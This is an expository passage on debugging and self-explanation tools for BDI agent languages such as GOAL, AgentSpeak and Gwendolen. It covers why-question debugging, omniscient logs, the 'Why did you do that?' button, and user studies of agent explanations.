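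Winikoff went further that year, arguing that agent programming languages were little used and that researchers should stop designing them. In 2014, Hindriks responded to slow uptake by asking for quantitative comparisons with other approaches, such as object-oriented programming, and for more attention to what developers need, including testing tools, ease of use and speed. These positions are partly compatible, since researchers can improve the tools for an existing language without designing a new one, but Marbel is a new language, though a smaller one.

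The comparisons that Hindriks asked for remain scarce. Koeman quotes an early industrial paper claiming that BDI technology raised productivity by an average of 350% in complex business applications, but that figure is not about GOAL. According to *Intelligent Agents are More Complex* (2021), the arguments for treating agent software engineering as a separate field were still mostly philosophical and qualitative.

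The Delft courses don't show whether students would have built better or worse bots in another language, such as Java, because all the students used GOAL. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups the same task and equal training in different languages. EIS removes one practical obstacle to such an experiment, since agents written in different languages can use it to control the same bots.

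## Debugging, explanation and the case for inspectable reasoning

Winikoff had to work out why the robot kept returning to block 44 before he could repair it. In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) proposed a way for programmers to use the program itself to find such explanations. He argued that an agent's behaviour "can be traced back to basically two sources": its beliefs and goals, which give it reasons for acting, and the evaluation of its rules, which largely determines what it then does.

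According to the GOAL project's wiki page *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, the psychologist Bertram Malle found that about 80% of people's explanations of intentional behaviour cite reasons such as beliefs and desires. A GOAL agent also chooses its actions using stored beliefs and goals, so an explanation of its behaviour can cite the ones its rules checked. An explanation that someone made up afterwards could sound just as plausible but be wrong.

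### Answers that lead to further questions

*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) summarises Hindriks's definitions of why an agent acts or believes something. Under these definitions, an agent performed an action because a rule's condition and the action's precondition both held. It believes something because that follows from its fixed knowledge, or because an earlier change to its beliefs made it true.

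Suppose a programmer asks why the Blocks World agent moved d onto c. The first rule applied because the agent's goal has d on c and c was already in position, and the precondition held because both blocks were clear. The programmer can then ask why the agent believed c was clear. The agent had moved b, the block on top of c, to the table because b was misplaced. Further questions lead back to the starting position, which Hindriks's definition doesn't cover because it leaves out initial beliefs.

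Winikoff objected that Hindriks had only sketched these questions and answers in English, had not considered how to record a run, and had apparently not implemented the idea. Hindriks also seems not to have known about the Whyline, a tool by Andrew Ko and Brad Myers that lets programmers ask why-questions about programs in Java and in Alice, a language for beginners. In their evaluations, the Whyline cut debugging time for Alice programmers by a factor of eight, and novices using it with Java were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. This is good evidence that why-questions help programmers, but neither Java nor Alice has beliefs or goals, so a language doesn't need them to support such questions.

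Winikoff worked out a formal version for AgentSpeak, in which an agent responds to an event by selecting a plan with several steps. He starts from the idea that an explanation is an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented the step in question. Because there can be many such points, the system gives the nearest and lets the programmer ask again. For a step S in a plan π that responds to an event t, the answer has three parts:

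why(S) = (t occurred) ∧ (the agent selected π) ∧ (every step before S in π succeeded)

The agent selects π if its condition holds and every earlier plan for the same event either doesn't apply or has already failed. GOAL needs only the shorter definition because a rule leads directly to an action, with no preceding steps to explain.

The two accounts also differ on how to explain why an agent does *not* believe something. Hindriks follows Prolog and treats this as the question of why the agent believes the opposite. Winikoff thinks this can miss the cause. If a robot doesn't believe it has visited room 3, the useful answer may be that it never went there, and the programmer will want to know why not. Winikoff concedes that such answers are speculative and that there may be many of them, since many steps could have made the belief true.

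### Finding a fault in four questions

Winikoff's example is an AgentSpeak program for Blocks World for Teams with a single robot. Rooms 1 to 4 contain a red, a blue, a blue and a yellow block, and the robot has to deliver red, yellow and blue in that order. It delivers the first two correctly and picks up b3, the blue block in room 3. It then goes to b2, the other blue block, and tries to pick that up too instead of delivering b3. This fails because the robot can hold only one block.

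The programmer asks four questions:

1. *Why did the robot try to pick up b2?* It had selected the plan for fetching a block. The plan's condition held because b2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the robot was not holding b2.
2. *Why didn't it go to the drop zone instead?* It did, but later. The programmer now suspects the fetching plan's condition or its place in the program.
3. *Why did the condition hold?* The robot had put down the yellow block, which made blue the next colour. It already knew that b2 was blue and was not holding it.
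4. *Why did it believe it was not holding b2?* That had been true since the start.

The last answer leads the programmer to the fault. The condition checks whether the robot is holding the block it is about to fetch, but it should check whether the robot is holding any block. The fault had no effect on the first two deliveries because there was only one red block and one yellow one.

Every answer was correct, but none of them showed that the condition was wrong. The programmer had to notice that herself, because the program doesn't contain the condition she meant to write. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* likewise argues that much of the knowledge needed to explain intelligent systems, including why their designers rejected the alternatives, exists only in the designers' heads.

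The answers in the example came from Winikoff's working prototype, which had no user interface. He left testing it with programmers to future work.

### Stepping through the code

At Delft, Koeman worked with Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker on more conventional tools for GOAL. GOAL's previous debugger could pause an agent at certain points in its decision cycle, but it didn't show which code the agent was executing. *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) describes a replacement that lets programmers step through the code while inspecting the agent's beliefs and goals. The new debugger can still pause at points in the cycle, because some events, such as the arrival of a message, don't correspond to any line of the program.

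More than 200 first-year students used the debugger for six weeks while working in pairs on a team of agents for Blocks World for Teams. The 94 pairs who filled in a questionnaire had spent about a third of their time on debugging and testing, and about a quarter of it in the debugger. They considered stepping through the code and inspecting the agent's state the debugger's most useful features. On average, they rated source-level debugging 3.2 out of 5 for locating faults, where 3 meant "somewhat effective".

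In their questionnaire, Koeman and colleagues never asked students to compare a source-level debugger with a purely cycle-based one, so it doesn't support their conclusion that agent programmers prefer the source-level debugger. Students who spent a larger share of their time in this debugger rated it slightly higher (a correlation of 0.235). The team takes this to mean that the tool becomes effective with practice, but students who found it helpful may have used it more.

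Several students complained that debugging changed what their agents did. When they paused one agent, the others kept collecting blocks, so they were no longer examining the run that had gone wrong.

### Recording a run

A recording avoids this problem, since the programmer can examine the run after it has ended. But existing tools for recording programs in languages like Java slow them down by a factor of 2 to 300. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker reasoned in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (2017) that recording an agent should slow it down much less, because the log needs to contain only the agent's high-level decisions, not every computation behind them.

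GOAL logs each actual change to the agent's beliefs and goals, along with the percepts, the messages and the path through the code. Feeding the percepts and messages back in isn't enough to replay a run if the agent tries its rules in random order, because the same input can then produce a different run. Recording actions instead of changes would also fail, because inserting a belief the agent already has changes nothing, and a debugger that undid the action by deleting the belief would reconstruct the wrong state.

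The team measured the overhead on one randomly chosen GOAL program with four agents in the game Unreal Tournament 3. The figures are totals for the four agents, averaged over ten one-minute runs.

| What GOAL recorded | Decision cycles | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Percepts, messages and changes of mental state | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| All of these and code locations | 2,937 | 21 MB |
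| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

The agents completed about 10% fewer cycles with the log the team chose than with no recording, and about 90% fewer with a log that stored every state in full.

A slower agent might also behave differently, so the team tested whether recording changed which failures occurred. They ran 84 single-agent programs and 42 three-agent programs written by pairs of students almost 23,000 times in total in Blocks World for Teams. The same failures appeared with and without recording, and the number of runs needed to reproduce them did not differ significantly. These results exclude a few cases that took more than 500 runs.

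The test also showed why programmers need a log. One run was enough to reproduce all the known failures of a single agent, but the three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average and in a few cases as many as 300. A programmer who sees a team of agents fail once may need many runs to see the same failure again.

The programmer views the log as a table, with a row for each kind of belief, goal, action or module and a column for each step. Clicking on a cell returns the agent to its state at that moment. In one example, a robot had the goal of holding a block and was standing next to it, but never picked it up. The programmer filtered the table for states in which both conditions were true, stepped through the code from there, and found that some rules were in the wrong order. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker demonstrated the table in GOAL in 2017, in *Omniscient Debugging for GOAL Agents in Eclipse*.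 Its features were still under development, and they had not yet tested whether it helps programmers find faults faster.

### The "Why did you do that?" button

The log was also meant to support the why-questions that Hindriks had proposed. In 2019, he and Koeman joined researchers at the University of Liverpool to present a version for people who use robots but don't program them. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes its implementation for Gwendolen, another BDI language. A Gwendolen agent can switch between several unfinished plans, so the log numbers each plan because an explanation could otherwise link an action to the wrong one.

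A complete log is too detailed for most users, because it includes every plan the agent considered and every condition it checked. The software selects only the entries that led directly to the action. By default, it reports the plan that contained the action, the event that prompted that plan, and the condition that made the plan applicable. It leaves out the success of the plan's earlier steps, which Winikoff includes for programmers. Users can click on parts of an explanation to learn more. After asking why a robot lifted some rubble, for example, they can ask why it believed it was at position (5,5).

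The software then translates the logic into English using a dictionary that people write for each application. One entry turns `state(X)` into "the robot is in state X", and general rules turn symbols such as `+!` into "added the goal". If an entry misdescribes what a piece of logic stands for, users will get a fluent but false explanation, even if the log is correct.

The team tried the prototype on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The program's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to expert operators of such aircraft. But the developers had also guided the writing of the dictionary, and no operators took part. The prototype can't explain why a robot did not do something.

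### What users made of explanations

Hindriks had already co-written a user study, *Do You Get It?* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010). It used a GOAL agent that cooked pancakes and arranged its actions in a tree of goals and subgoals. The study compared three ways of explaining an action: by the goal directly above it in the tree, by the belief that made it possible, or by what the agent would do next. Thirty people took part, ten for each kind of explanation, and each person rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness.

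Explanations that cited the goal did slightly better on average. The best kind of explanation depended on the action, but not in the way the team had predicted. Participants also composed their own explanations from elements of the tree. Broekens and colleagues concluded from these that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal, such as the belief that made the action possible. They advised programmers to give agents meaningful goals, since a goal that exists only to organise the code explains little to a user. Marbel dropped declarative goals, so its agents may have no goal for an explanation to cite.

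The audience for an explanation also matters. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (2017), Kaptein, Broekens, Hindriks and colleagues had a small humanoid robot explain actions meant to help people manage type 1 diabetes to 19 children and 19 adults. The adults were significantly more inclined than the children to prefer explanations that cited goals over those that cited beliefs.

Frank Kaptein then tested explanations over a much longer period in a doctoral project that Hindriks co-supervised. Children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used a support system for two and a half to three months, alternating between explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations that used emotions, and no explanations. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) reports that the children followed the system's task suggestions more often when it didn't explain them. He had expected explanations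 to increase motivation, and the study doesn't establish why they didn't. The result counts against using explanations to get people to follow advice, but it doesn't show that the children understood the system less well. A child who knows the reason for a suggestion may be better able to turn it down.

These studies measured what people liked, found useful or went along with. They didn't test whether an explanation helped anyone predict what the agent would do next, which would be necessary to support a claim about predictability.

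### From explanation to accountability

Hindriks's *Debugging is explaining* makes a claim about finding defects and only implies a link to accountability. The paper on the button, which he wrote with four others, comes closer. It cites researchers who argue that explanations help users to form an accurate picture of a robot's reasoning and to develop trust in it. This argument extends to accountability if an investigator could use the same log after an accident to see which beliefs, goals and rules led to the action. That is plausible, but it would work better for some actions than for others.

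An agent's choices are harder to explain when its program is underspecified. Suppose the Blocks World agent moves d to the table when it could have put d straight onto c. Its belief that d was misplaced explains why the move was allowed, but not why the agent chose it over the better one. The agent had no reason for that choice, because it chose arbitrarily. The log can show which rule the agent applied. If GOAL tries the rules in a fixed order, the agent applied that rule because it came first in the program, which is a fact about the code and not about the agent's beliefs or goals.

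Large programs are also difficult because a person may be able to read every rule and still not see how the rules interact. In their paper on the debugger, Koeman and colleagues point out that errors can appear in seemingly unrelated parts of a set of rules. The team had also found that the most common failure, not selecting the right action, usually results from a fault much earlier in the run. Why-questions address this problem by letting the programmer trace the chain of causes back without searching the whole log. Winikoff's example needed four questions for a program of five plans and one robot. His prototype did not handle multiple agents, which the Delft students had ranked as the aspect that made debugging hardest.

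The chain of reasons in the button's explanations also has to end somewhere, and for a belief that came from the robot's sensors, the final reason is "percept". If a camera misidentifies a blue block as red, the robot will deliver the wrong block, and the explanation will correctly state that the robot believed the block was red. Hindriks takes the processing that produces percepts for granted in his account of GOAL, so the reason for the mistake lies outside the agent program. But if the log contains a false percept and the rules responded to it as intended, the investigator knows to examine the camera and its software next.
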